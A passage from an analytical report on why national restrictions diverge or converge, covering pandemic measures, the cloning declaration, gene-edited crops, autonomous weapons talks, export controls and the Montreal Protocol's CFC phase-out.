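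Sweden had nearly 5,000 confirmed cases on 1 April. It had already banned gatherings of more than 50 people, and a ban on visits to care homes took effect that day. Otherwise it relied largely on advice, asking older people to limit their contacts and everyone else to work from home if they could. Universities and upper secondary schools taught online, but schools for younger children stayed open. Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist, argued that people had to be able to keep up the measures for a long time.

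The Swedish government recommended online teaching for older pupils, and nearly all their schools complied. One coder might record this as a recommendation and another as a partial closure, which would change Sweden's score. With a few such choices, a coder could defend any score from about 50 to 65, but even the highest is about 20 points below Italy's.

National law explains some of the difference. Sweden's constitution has no state of emergency for a peacetime epidemic, and ministers traditionally leave such decisions to expert agencies. But in April 2020 the Swedish parliament gave the government temporary powers to close places such as shopping centres, and the government let them expire in June without using them. New Zealand's government ordered people to stay at home before the legal basis was in place, and a court later ruled that the order had been unlawful for its first nine days,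 though justified. In both countries, the government's view of what was necessary seems to have mattered more than its existing legal powers.

All three governments wanted to fight the pandemic, but they had different objectives. Italy tried to bring down a large outbreak, New Zealand tried to avoid any outbreak, and Sweden tried to keep the spread slow enough for its hospitals to cope. To set a common rule on strictness, they would have had to agree on which objective was right.

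The same rules would not have protected every country equally either. In *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach (2022) modelled the first wave in 40 countries and estimated that measures such as school closures and stay-at-home orders worked better in New Zealand, Switzerland and Iceland than in France, Singapore and South Africa.

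### Copying the neighbours

Countries differed in how strict their restrictions were, but many imposed them at about the same time. In March 2020, about 80% of the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the same four restrictive measures within two weeks. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, found this surprising because the countries differed in their hospitals, the age of their populations and how far the virus had spread. Epidemiologists had advised governments to fit the timing to local conditions.

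The researchers argue that governments copied one another. When nobody knows whether a policy works, following others gives a government some protection from blame, because critics cannot accuse it of lagging behind. To test this, they used daily data from 15 January to 30 March to model whether a country adopted each measure nationwide sooner when more countries in its region had already done so. The model accounted for differences in the epidemic, the health system and the population. They concluded that other countries' decisions strongly influenced governments. More democratic countries acted later but responded more to what nearby countries did.

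Countries in the same region could also have acted together because the virus reached them together. Sebhatu and colleagues looked at neighbours for this reason. If governments were only reacting to a worldwide shock, nearby countries should influence them no more than distant ones. The test is sensible but not decisive, because neighbours also exchange more travellers and so more infections, and official case counts that spring were too poor to correct for this fully. The same difficulty affects Melnick's finding that countries pass climate laws in step with one another.

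The popularity of bans on mass gatherings makes it more plausible that governments copied each other. These bans were among the most common measures, but a simulation that many politicians cited, published by a team at Imperial College London on 16 March, suggested that they would have relatively little effect on deaths. The team stressed that its estimates were uncertain. Many governments had already adopted the bans by then, so they were not defying the report, but they had no strong evidence for the bans either.

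If the researchers are right, copying made national restrictions more alike than the Regulations did. No agreement required these countries to close their schools in the same fortnight. But a country can copy a measure without sharing the circumstances that justified it. A country that copies a neighbour with a much larger epidemic may lock down too early and exhaust people's patience, and one that waits for its neighbours may lock down too late. Copying also doesn't oblige any government to keep the measure in place, so national restrictions can diverge again just as quickly.

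### Trust and capacity

Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021), in *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, studied the same weeks and were struck by how much governments differed. They looked at how many confirmed cases each of up to 31 European countries had when it closed its schools and when it imposed a national lockdown, treating a low number as a fast response. They then compared these numbers with measures of trust, government quality, party ideology and health care, usually one at a time and always adjusting for population size.

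The two studies are compatible because governments can adopt the same measures in the same month while facing outbreaks of very different sizes. If cases double every three days, a country that waits two weeks longer will have about 25 times as many cases when it acts.

Toshkov and colleagues found that countries with more capable governments were slower to act. A country one standard deviation higher on an index of government effectiveness had almost 200% more cases when it closed its schools. A country one standard deviation higher in trust between citizens had 240% more. Decentralised countries and those that experts had rated as better prepared for an epidemic were also slower. Countries acted faster if they had a separate health ministry or a governing party with more authoritarian values. Those whose health minister had medical training closed schools earlier.

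Some of the slower countries were among the first the virus reached. When the researchers allowed for the date of the first case, national income and hospital capacity, the link with government effectiveness weakened but did not disappear. A country that scored one standard deviation higher on effectiveness still had roughly twice as many cases when it closed its schools.

The researchers suggest that less effective governments acted early because they knew their hospitals could not cope. Ministers in Greece and Ireland publicly gave this reason. More capable governments may have been too confident. Separately, high trust could reduce the need for orders, because a government can expect people to follow its advice. Besley and Dann (2023), in *Why political trust and voluntary compliance have been key to government pandemic responsiveness in Europe*, likewise treat voluntary compliance as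 one of the foundations of a state's capacity to respond. On this view, Sweden's and Italy's scores differ partly because their governments chose different methods. A Swedish recommendation may have kept almost as many people at home as an order would have in a country with less trust in the authorities.

Toshkov and colleagues present these results as associations that suggest hypotheses, not as proof of causes. With so few countries, they could not separate copying from independent decisions. Counting confirmed cases is also a problem, because well-run countries probably tested more people and so found more of their infections. A country that tested a lot would appear to have acted later than one that tested little, even if both closed their schools at the same real stage of the epidemic. The researchers found broadly similar results when they counted days since the first confirmed case,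 but a country that tests more will also find its first case sooner. The true effect of capacity could therefore be considerably smaller than the estimate.

Even so, the finding suggests that weak institutions do not always lead to looser rules. They often leave countries with incomplete rules for implementing the chemical weapons ban, but in March 2020 they may have been a reason to adopt strict COVID-19 rules early.

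### How countries settle expert disputes

Experts in different countries had much the same limited knowledge of the virus. Sheila Jasanoff and Stephen Hilgartner, who study the relations between science and politics, led a project comparing how governments and publics used that knowledge to make decisions. Research teams wrote about their own countries, and the project's first report, in January 2021, covered 16 countries.

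The report sorted countries into three broad types: control, consensus and chaos. In Taiwan (control), the authorities acted early and most people accepted their right to do so. In Germany (consensus), politicians, scientists and regional governments argued until they reached positions most of them could support. In the United States (chaos), the president, state governors and scientific advisers contradicted one another in public, and wearing a mask became a sign of party loyalty.

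Jasanoff uses the term "civic epistemology" for the established ways a society decides whose knowledge should count in public decisions. An epidemiologist's paper can settle a question in one country and cause a dispute in another. Better scientific advice alone would therefore not make national rules uniform, because countries differ over who may interpret it and what risks are worth taking.

Sweden supported strict environmental rules when it joined the European Union, yet it was among the least restrictive countries in Europe in the spring of 2020. The popular theory that some nations are more cautious than others does not easily explain both positions. Sweden's trust in an expert agency can, since the agency could recommend either strict or loose rules.

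Researchers assigned the types after seeing how each country had behaved, which weakens the approach. A country counts as chaotic partly because its people fought over the measures, so calling it chaotic does not fully explain the fighting. Such case studies also cannot show how much of the difference in strictness comes from political culture and how much from the size of the outbreak or the number of hospital beds. They are more useful for explaining why countries with the same evidence made different decisions.

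### What governments chose afterwards

After the pandemic, governments revised the International Health Regulations (IHR) in June 2024 but did not give WHO more authority over national restrictions. The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", but WHO's recommendations remained non-binding. The amended text, in the version published by the Council of the EU, adds a commitment to equity and solidarity. It also requires each party to have a National IHR Authority that coordinates how the Regulations are carried out at home.

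States can also opt out of amendments, so the parties no longer all follow the same text. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025 and has since left WHO. Some governments had earlier rejected the 2022 amendments, and WHO's consolidated text, *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), notes that those amendments do not apply to them.

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty, on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. Under one clause, nothing in the agreement gives WHO's secretariat any authority over a party's laws or policies. In particular, WHO cannot require a country to ban or accept travellers, make vaccination compulsory or impose a lockdown.

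The clause took no power away from WHO, which had never been able to order a lockdown. Negotiators included it largely to answer a public campaign claiming that the treaty would end national sovereignty. The clause is still informative because governments were willing to put it in writing so soon after a pandemic that had killed millions. They may have been right to keep these decisions for themselves. A lockdown that suits a country with a large outbreak could be pointless in one with no cases, and WHO's single set of travel advice in early 2020 had not suited every country.

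Governments have a stronger case for common rules on sharing viruses and vaccines, since a virus sample from one country can help produce a vaccine for all of them. But they disagree about the terms. According to Jit and colleagues, Indonesia once suspended information sharing with WHO after a company used Indonesian bird flu data to develop a vaccine and sold it back to the country. The Pandemic Agreement leaves these terms to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

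Negotiators thus used the framework method and postponed the hardest bargain. However, while states could join the 1992 climate convention before the Kyoto Protocol existed, they cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until its annex is finished, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing annex* reports. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force.

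The annex missed its original deadline of May 2026. Talks in September ended without consensus on which pathogens it should cover, what countries must do when they detect one, and which laboratories and databases may take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Ramakrishnan, who writes for the advocacy group Third World Network, also reports that delegates from both rich and poor countries described the atmosphere as calm and saw positions moving closer. Another round ended on 13 November 2026 with the text unfinished. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as the assembly of May 2027, two years after governments adopted the treaty.

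## Disputed definitions and changing techniques: cloning, gene editing and autonomous weapons

Governments that want to restrict a new technology may not agree on what they are restricting, such as which plants count as genetically modified or which weapons count as autonomous. One technique can also have several uses, and one country may want to ban a use that another wants to fund. Scientists also keep inventing techniques after diplomats have finished an agreement's text.

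### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government can change a new technology's course fairly cheaply, but doesn't yet know enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, companies and their customers depend on the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive.

Rabitz applies a similar argument to agreements between states. Early on, uncertainty leads governments to different estimates of what they will gain or lose from a technology. A few countries also hold most of the capacity, so they would lose the most from limits, while the others mainly see the risks. For instance, governments with strong agricultural biotechnology industries prefer rules that do not hinder exports, while those with weak ones prefer precaution.

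Both obstacles shrink as knowledge and technology spread. But by then industries, agencies and laws have developed around the technology, which makes it hard to change course. This is called lock-in. The weak early rules add to it because negotiators build on them instead of starting again.

Rabitz's main example is nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency issued non-binding safety standards in 1978. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments concluded two conventions within a year, but these covered warning and helping other countries after an accident, not preventing one. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety turned existing technical standards into legal duties, but its provisions for review were weak.

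The argument depends on comparing the actual rules with those states would have made without lock-in, which nobody can observe. Governments might have kept the old standards because they thought them adequate or didn't want foreigners supervising their reactors. Rabitz offers the case as an illustration, and it does not rule out these explanations.

### The cloning treaty that became a declaration

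To clone a person, a biologist would replace the nucleus of a human egg with that of one of the person's body cells. If the egg develops into an embryo, the embryo has almost the same genes as the person. Reproductive cloning and cloning for research both start with these steps. Reproductive cloning means implanting the embryo in a womb to produce a child. Cloning for research, often called therapeutic cloning, means extracting stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it.

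In 2001, a few years after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning. The UN General Assembly set up a committee that December to consider one. Almost no government wanted to allow reproductive cloning, but governments disagreed about whether the treaty should also cover cloning for research.

By autumn 2003 the Assembly's legal committee had two rival proposals, listed with their sponsors in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. Costa Rica had drafted a convention against all human cloning, and 45 countries, including the United States, Italy and Spain, sponsored a resolution supporting a total ban. Fourteen others, including Belgium, Britain, China and Japan, wanted a treaty that banned reproductive cloning and let each state decide whether to ban, suspend or regulate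 cloning for research.

The committee voted on neither proposal. On 6 November 2003, Iran moved on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference to postpone the question for two years, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. All fourteen sponsors of the narrower proposal voted to postpone, as did France and Germany, which had originally proposed the treaty. These countries presumably expected a total ban to win if it came to a vote.

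The Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but the disagreement remained. In November 2004 the committee avoided another close vote by abandoning the treaty and working on a declaration instead. The Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) reports that 36 countries were absent, so fewer than half of the 191 members voted for it.

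The United Nations declaration asks states to ban all types of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which makes this a call for a total ban, or "to the extent that", which leaves each government to decide which forms are incompatible. According to the press release on the vote, South Africa's delegate called the language deliberately ambiguous and considered therapeutic cloning consistent with it. India and the Netherlands voted against the declaration because others could interpret it as a total ban. Norway, which had banned both reproductive and therapeutic cloning at home, also voted against it because the text lacked consensus.

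Britain's delegate said the Assembly had missed the chance for a treaty banning reproductive cloning because some states would not accept that others might permit research. Singapore's delegate said that all states still agreed on banning reproductive cloning but that the initiative had been "hijacked". Both countries wanted to protect their own research, so neither was neutral. Costa Rica's delegate blamed a small group of states that had rejected any mention of human life.

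The votes support Britain and Singapore on the main point. Belgium, China, France, India and Spain all voted against the declaration while restating their opposition to reproductive cloning. A treaty banning only reproductive cloning would have required nothing they objected to. Supporters of a total ban had a reason to refuse one. They saw destroying a cloned embryo as taking a human life, and a treaty that banned only births could look like approval of research that destroyed embryos. But because they insisted on the wider ban, they got a non-binding declaration instead of either treaty.

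The lack of a treaty against reproductive cloning may have mattered little in practice. Almost no government wanted such cloning, so a treaty would have required little change, though it would have obliged some parties to pass laws they still lack. Britain makes reproductive cloning a crime and licenses cloning for research, while Germany forbids both. The United States, the most powerful advocate of a total ban, has no federal ban on either. The House of Representatives passed a total ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but both bills failed in the Senate, where members were divided over research cloning much as countries were at the United Nations.

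### One edited tomato, three sets of rules

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000, covers trade in "living modified organisms". For example, the importing country must normally consent before the first shipment of modified seeds for planting. The European Union and Japan are parties, but the United States is not.

The Protocol defines a living modified organism as one that has "a novel combination of genetic material obtained through the use of modern biotechnology". Modern biotechnology includes laboratory techniques for working with DNA that overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination and that traditional breeders do not use. This definition suited the modified crops of the time, such as maize with a gene from a bacterium.

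Twelve years later, scientists described the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which breeders can use to cut a plant's DNA at a chosen place. The cell often repairs the cut imperfectly and may lose a few nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. The same loss can happen by chance in a field. CRISPR is a laboratory technique applied to DNA, but it is unclear whether a plant missing a few letters has a "novel combination" of genetic material, or whether the technique has overcome any natural barrier.

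Suppose a breeder deletes ten nucleotides from one tomato gene so that the fruit softens more slowly, then removes all traces of the editing tools. The finished plant contains no foreign DNA.

In the European Union, a 2001 directive regulates genetically modified organisms (GMOs) but exempts older ways of causing mutations, such as radiation. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exemption does not extend to mutation techniques that appeared or were mostly developed after the directive. A breeder who uses gene editing to delete DNA from a tomato therefore has to get the tomato authorised and labelled as a GMO, while a breeder who produces the same deletion with radiation does not.

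The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), adopted on 17 June, will change this. It creates a category 1 for edited plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and exempts them from the GMO laws. For edits like this one, the main conditions are:

- Each change replaces or inserts at most 20 nucleotides, or deletes any number.
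- No protein-coding sequence contains more than three such changes.
- The whole plant has at most 20 changes for each copy of its genome, which would be 40 for a tomato with two copies.

The tomato easily meets them. It would not qualify if the breeder had intended the edit to make it tolerate a herbicide or produce a known insecticide, however small the change. Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the new law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but that most of it applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old rules still apply to the tomato.

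**In the United States**, no single statute covers modified plants, and agencies rely on older laws about pests, pesticides and food. In 2020 the Department of Agriculture exempted plants with a simple deletion like this one. A federal court struck down that rule in December 2024, and the department restored its earlier regulations, which apply mainly to organisms made with genetic material from plant pests. The finished tomato contains no such material, so it would probably not be covered by those regulations either.

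Japan's government decided in 2019 that a gene-edited organism that retains no foreign DNA is not a living modified organism under the law that implements the Protocol. It asks developers to notify it before they sell such an organism. In December 2020 it accepted a notification for a tomato edited to contain more of a compound that may lower blood pressure.

| Jurisdiction | Party to the Protocol | What the breeder does before selling the seeds |
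|---|---|---|
| EU, until July 2028 | Yes | Obtains a GMO authorisation and labels the seeds as GMOs |
| EU, from July 2028 | Yes | Obtains a declaration of category 1 status and labels the seeds as such |
| Japan | Yes | Notifies the government |
| United States | No | May consult the food regulator, which encourages this but does not require it |

The EU and Japan accepted the same definition but treated the same plant in opposite ways. Japan's rule is closer to that of the United States, which never joined the agreement. The new law brings the EU nearer to both, but organic farmers there will still be barred from using the tomato. It also makes the rules more uniform within the EU, because member states, which may prohibit the cultivation of GMOs on their territory, lose that power over category 1 plants.

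The EU changed the rule partly because the old one was hard to enforce. According to the new regulation, the EU's network of testing laboratories found in 2023 that no analytical method can distinguish two plants with identical DNA, whether that DNA resulted from breeding, natural mutation or CRISPR. A customs officer would therefore have to rely on the breeder's paperwork.

The reform partly contradicts Rabitz's theory, because the EU changed the substance of a long-established system instead of merely hardening it. However, the change took eight years after the court's ruling, and the EU has a legislature that can outvote a reluctant government. The parties to the Cartagena Protocol have no such body, and their definition has not changed since 2000. The new EU law also exempts category 1 plants from the EU regulation on cross-border movements of GMOs. A country that still considers the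 tomato a living modified organism could require exporters to ask permission before the seeds arrive, and a European exporter might not know about this requirement.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework agreement whose protocols cover arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

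Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as weapons that, once a person activates them, select a target and attack without anyone having to approve the strike. The US military's definition is similar. This definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it covers some fairly old weapons. Israel's Harpy, which armies have used since the 1990s, is a drone that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives into the source.

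In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition. A weapon would count only if it was lethal, operated without human control throughout its mission, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately, and learned from its surroundings in ways that exceeded human expectations. The Harpy doesn't learn, so it would not count. Probably no existing weapon has all five features, so a ban on such weapons might not require any army to give up a weapon it already has.

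A ban based on the broader definition would cover many of the guns and missiles that defend ships against incoming missiles, which may have to fire before a sailor can approve each shot. Most campaigners therefore don't propose to ban everything the definition covers. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Governments would have to agree on what counts as meaningful control. One might accept an officer choosing the area and hours of an attack, while another might require a person to confirm each target.

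Such a rule would also be hard to verify. The same drone may be able to wait for approval or attack without it, depending on its software, and an inspector could not tell the difference from the outside. Anews notes that public information often does not show how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

### The November 2026 review conference

A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of possible rules but had not decided whether the rules should be legally binding. The parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, and under the consensus rule any one of them could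 have blocked it.

Diplomats told reporters that Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report. Delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

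According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the conference a missed opportunity. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

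Rabitz's theory fits the positions of the opponents fairly well, since all three have advanced weapons industries. He also expects agreement to become easier as the technology spreads, though this is less clear. Countries that have fought with autonomous weapons, or that border one that has, may be less willing to give them up.

InfoCom also reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to negotiate outside the convention. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions this way. More than a hundred states joined each treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not join either. Since 2025, five countries that border Russia have left the mine treaty, saying they might need mines to defend themselves. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably contain a stricter rule than the convention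 can produce, but it would bind few of the armies furthest ahead in the technology.

### A shared list and separate licences

The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, avoids arguments over one general definition by listing specific goods. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, Japan and most of Europe, but not China. They agree by consensus on a list of weapons and a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The arrangement is not a treaty, but each member promises to control exports of the listed items. Members can revise the lists' technical entries without renegotiating everything else, as with the schedules of chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

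Each member decides for itself whether to license a particular sale. If one member refuses to let a company sell a listed laser to a foreign factory, another may approve the same sale the following month. For many dual-use goods, a member that approves a sale another has refused in the past three years is supposed to tell the others, but it doesn't need their permission. Two members can therefore have the same list in their laws while one exports freely and the other hardly at all.

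Members do not always adopt the list at the same time either. In 2013 they added certain tools connected with "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences, mainly because they were concerned about companies selling spying tools to repressive governments. The EU applied the new entry from the end of 2014. When the United States proposed its own version in 2015, security researchers objected that the wording would also cover ordinary tools for finding and reporting software flaws. The government withdrew the proposal, the members narrowed the entry in 2017, and the American rule took effect only in 2022. For seven years, a company could need a licence in Germany for a product that the corresponding American rule did not yet cover.

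Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its membership of the arrangement has made it much harder to agree on new entries for sensitive technology. Other members have increasingly coordinated outside it. From 2023 Spain, France, Britain, Canada and others adopted similar national controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip technology. The United States followed in September 2024 and waived its licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent rules, which gave other governments a reason to match the US list. In 2025 the EU added a group of such items to its common list.

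In October 2022 the United States, acting alone, restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for computing power and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the computing power of the restricted A100 but exchanged data slowly enough to stay below the second threshold. A year later the government dropped that threshold and changed how it measured performance. Laws that define powerful AI models by their training compute may need similar revisions.

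Japan and the Netherlands, which make machines essential for making chips, announced their own controls in 2023 after talks with Washington. Each wrote its own list of machines and issues its own licences, and neither names China in its rules. These parallel controls do not oblige any government to keep its own in place. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip than the A100, to approved customers in China.

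## Conditions under which national restrictions converged

National rules became much more alike on chemicals that damage the ozone layer and on money laundering. Governments agreed to restrict the chemicals through a binding treaty, the Montreal Protocol. For money laundering, they used non-binding standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which publicly lists countries that fall short.

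### From Vienna to Montreal

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while the European Community mainly capped its CFC production capacity at a level well above actual output. When treaty talks began, each side proposed an international version of its own policy.

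They could not agree on either, so in March 1985 governments adopted a framework agreement, the Vienna Convention. UNEP's *Article 2* reproduces its central duty, to take "appropriate measures" against activities that harm or are likely to harm the ozone layer. Parties do this according to their means and capabilities, and the article sets no limit or date for any chemical. The Vienna Convention is at least as vague as the 1992 climate convention. Yet governments signed the Montreal Protocol only thirty months later, so starting with a framework agreement does not by itself prevent uniform rules.

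The Montreal Protocol first covered five CFCs and three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, and identified each by its chemical formula, so a customs laboratory can test whether a cylinder contains CFC-11. No laboratory test can settle whether an edited tomato has a "novel combination" of genes, because the answer depends on how that phrase is interpreted.

The Montreal Protocol originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The consolidated text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), includes later changes and sets their limit at zero from 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person could delay compliance by ten years, and their limit for CFCs reached zero in 2010.

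### Counting in weighted tonnes

The Montreal Protocol limits both production and consumption. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot escape its limit by buying CFCs abroad. The limits weight each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, an estimate of the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11.

Suppose that an industrialised country consumed 100 tonnes of CFC-11 in 1986, along with 50 tonnes of CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuit boards. Their potentials are 1.0 and 0.8, so the country's controlled quantity was:

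**(100 × 1.0) + (50 × 0.8) = 140 weighted tonnes**

Under the Montreal Protocol, a developed country that consumed 140 tonnes of CFCs in 1986, weighted by their potential to deplete ozone, could consume at most 25% of that, or 35 weighted tonnes, in each of 1994 and 1995. It could use the whole allowance on 35 tonnes of CFC-11, on 43.75 tonnes of CFC-113, or on a mixture. Its government could also choose how to meet the limit. The United States, for example, taxed the chemicals and gave companies tradable allowances.

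These limits differed between countries at first. A country that had consumed 1,400 weighted tonnes in 1986 could still consume 350 in 1994, ten times as much as the country in the example. Because the limits were equal percentages of 1986 consumption, they became equal only at zero. Countries therefore had a good deal of discretion during the phase-out but almost none at the end.

The Protocol also made it difficult to inflate baselines the way governments did in the climate pledges. Negotiators chose 1986 as the base year after it had ended, so no government could increase its use to earn a larger allowance. Developing countries used their average for 1995 to 1997, which they could still influence, but the treaty capped that baseline at 0.3 kilograms per person.

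### Pressure on outsiders and money for poorer countries

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries that have not joined it. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. The parties later banned imports of some products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They decided it was not feasible to ban products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC-113.

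Parties to the Montreal Protocol banned CFC imports from non-parties, so a company could gain little by moving a CFC factory to a non-party. The ban was also a more credible penalty than most, because it protected the parties' own chemical companies from competitors that faced no limits.

Whether the trade bans apply to a country depends on what it does as well as on whether it has joined. Parties may exempt a non-party that meets the limits and submits data to prove it. Taiwan, which cannot join UN treaties, adopted the limits anyway. Conversely, a party that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical.

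The 1987 text included the trade provisions, but China and India still stayed out. They argued that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and should pay for the solution. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which industrialised countries finance. It pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance. If a refrigerator factory costs $3 million more to build without CFCs than with them, the fund can pay that $3 million but not the rest of the construction cost.

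The Protocol says that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on this money and on the transfer of technology. If either is inadequate, a country can report that it cannot meet its limits. The other parties must then consider the case and cannot use the non-compliance procedure against that country in the meantime.

China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the money mattered, but the trade bans were also taking effect in those years. Nobody can say whether the money or the trade bans alone would have been enough for either country to join.

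Russia differed because it was already a party and did not qualify for the fund. In 1995 it said it would miss the 1996 deadline. Governments again combined help with pressure. The other parties accepted a later timetable but restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors paid to close its factories. Russia stopped making CFCs in 2000.

### Tightening the limits

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a listed chemical through an "adjustment", which doesn't require a new round of ratifications. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years, and the parties then decide whether to make any adjustments. They must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including any that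 voted against it, normally six months after formal notice.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol soon used their power to adjust its controls. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. According to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the first change took effect on 7 March 1991, less than nine months after its adoption, whereas the Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol took eight years to enter into force.

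A country that joins the Protocol late must immediately meet the limits then in force, apart from any delay allowed for developing countries, so it cannot get easier terms by waiting. The Protocol also forbids reservations.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, not an adjustment, and LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* notes that an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. In 2016, for example, governments agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases that industry had adopted as substitutes for CFCs because they do not destroy ozone.

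The HFC limits are less uniform than those for CFCs. Most industrialised countries must cut HFCs to 15% of their baseline by 2036 and most developing countries to 20% by 2045, but some countries in each group follow a slower schedule. Countries with very hot climates can also get an exemption for air conditioning. None of the schedules reaches zero, so the permitted amounts will differ permanently unless the parties tighten the schedules.

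### Essential and critical uses

Even a limit of zero has exceptions. The parties can allow production for uses they agree are "essential", and for years they let companies make CFCs for asthma inhalers. An essential use had to have no acceptable alternative and be either necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society. The Protocol also does not count chemicals that factories use up entirely in making other chemicals.

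The exceptions for methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, were much larger. Industrialised countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, except for "critical" uses. A use could qualify if losing the gas would cause significant market disruption and growers had no feasible alternative. This test was easier to meet, and the United States obtained an exemption for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, largely for crops such as tomatoes and strawberries. The Protocol also sets no limit on methyl bromide used for quarantine or to treat goods before shipping.

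The same treaty, with the same kinds of trade rule and the same fund, produced a less uniform restriction on methyl bromide than on CFCs. The most likely reason is that growers had fewer good substitutes. They were also well organised, and their governments had agreed to a looser test for exemptions, perhaps for the same reason.

### Unreported CFC-11

By 2010 every party's limit for CFCs was zero, and reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006. The gas was still escaping from old foam and refrigerators, as scientists expected, but those emissions should have declined as the amount left in them fell.

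Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell about half as fast after 2012 as in the previous decade. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, from about 54,000. Changes in air circulation could explain part of the slowdown, so the true increase might be as little as half that.

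Several observations suggested that someone was emitting more CFC-11. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north because air mixes slowly across the equator. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with industrial gases from eastern Asia. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to release CFC-11 about twice as fast as it had fifteen years earlier. The researchers concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

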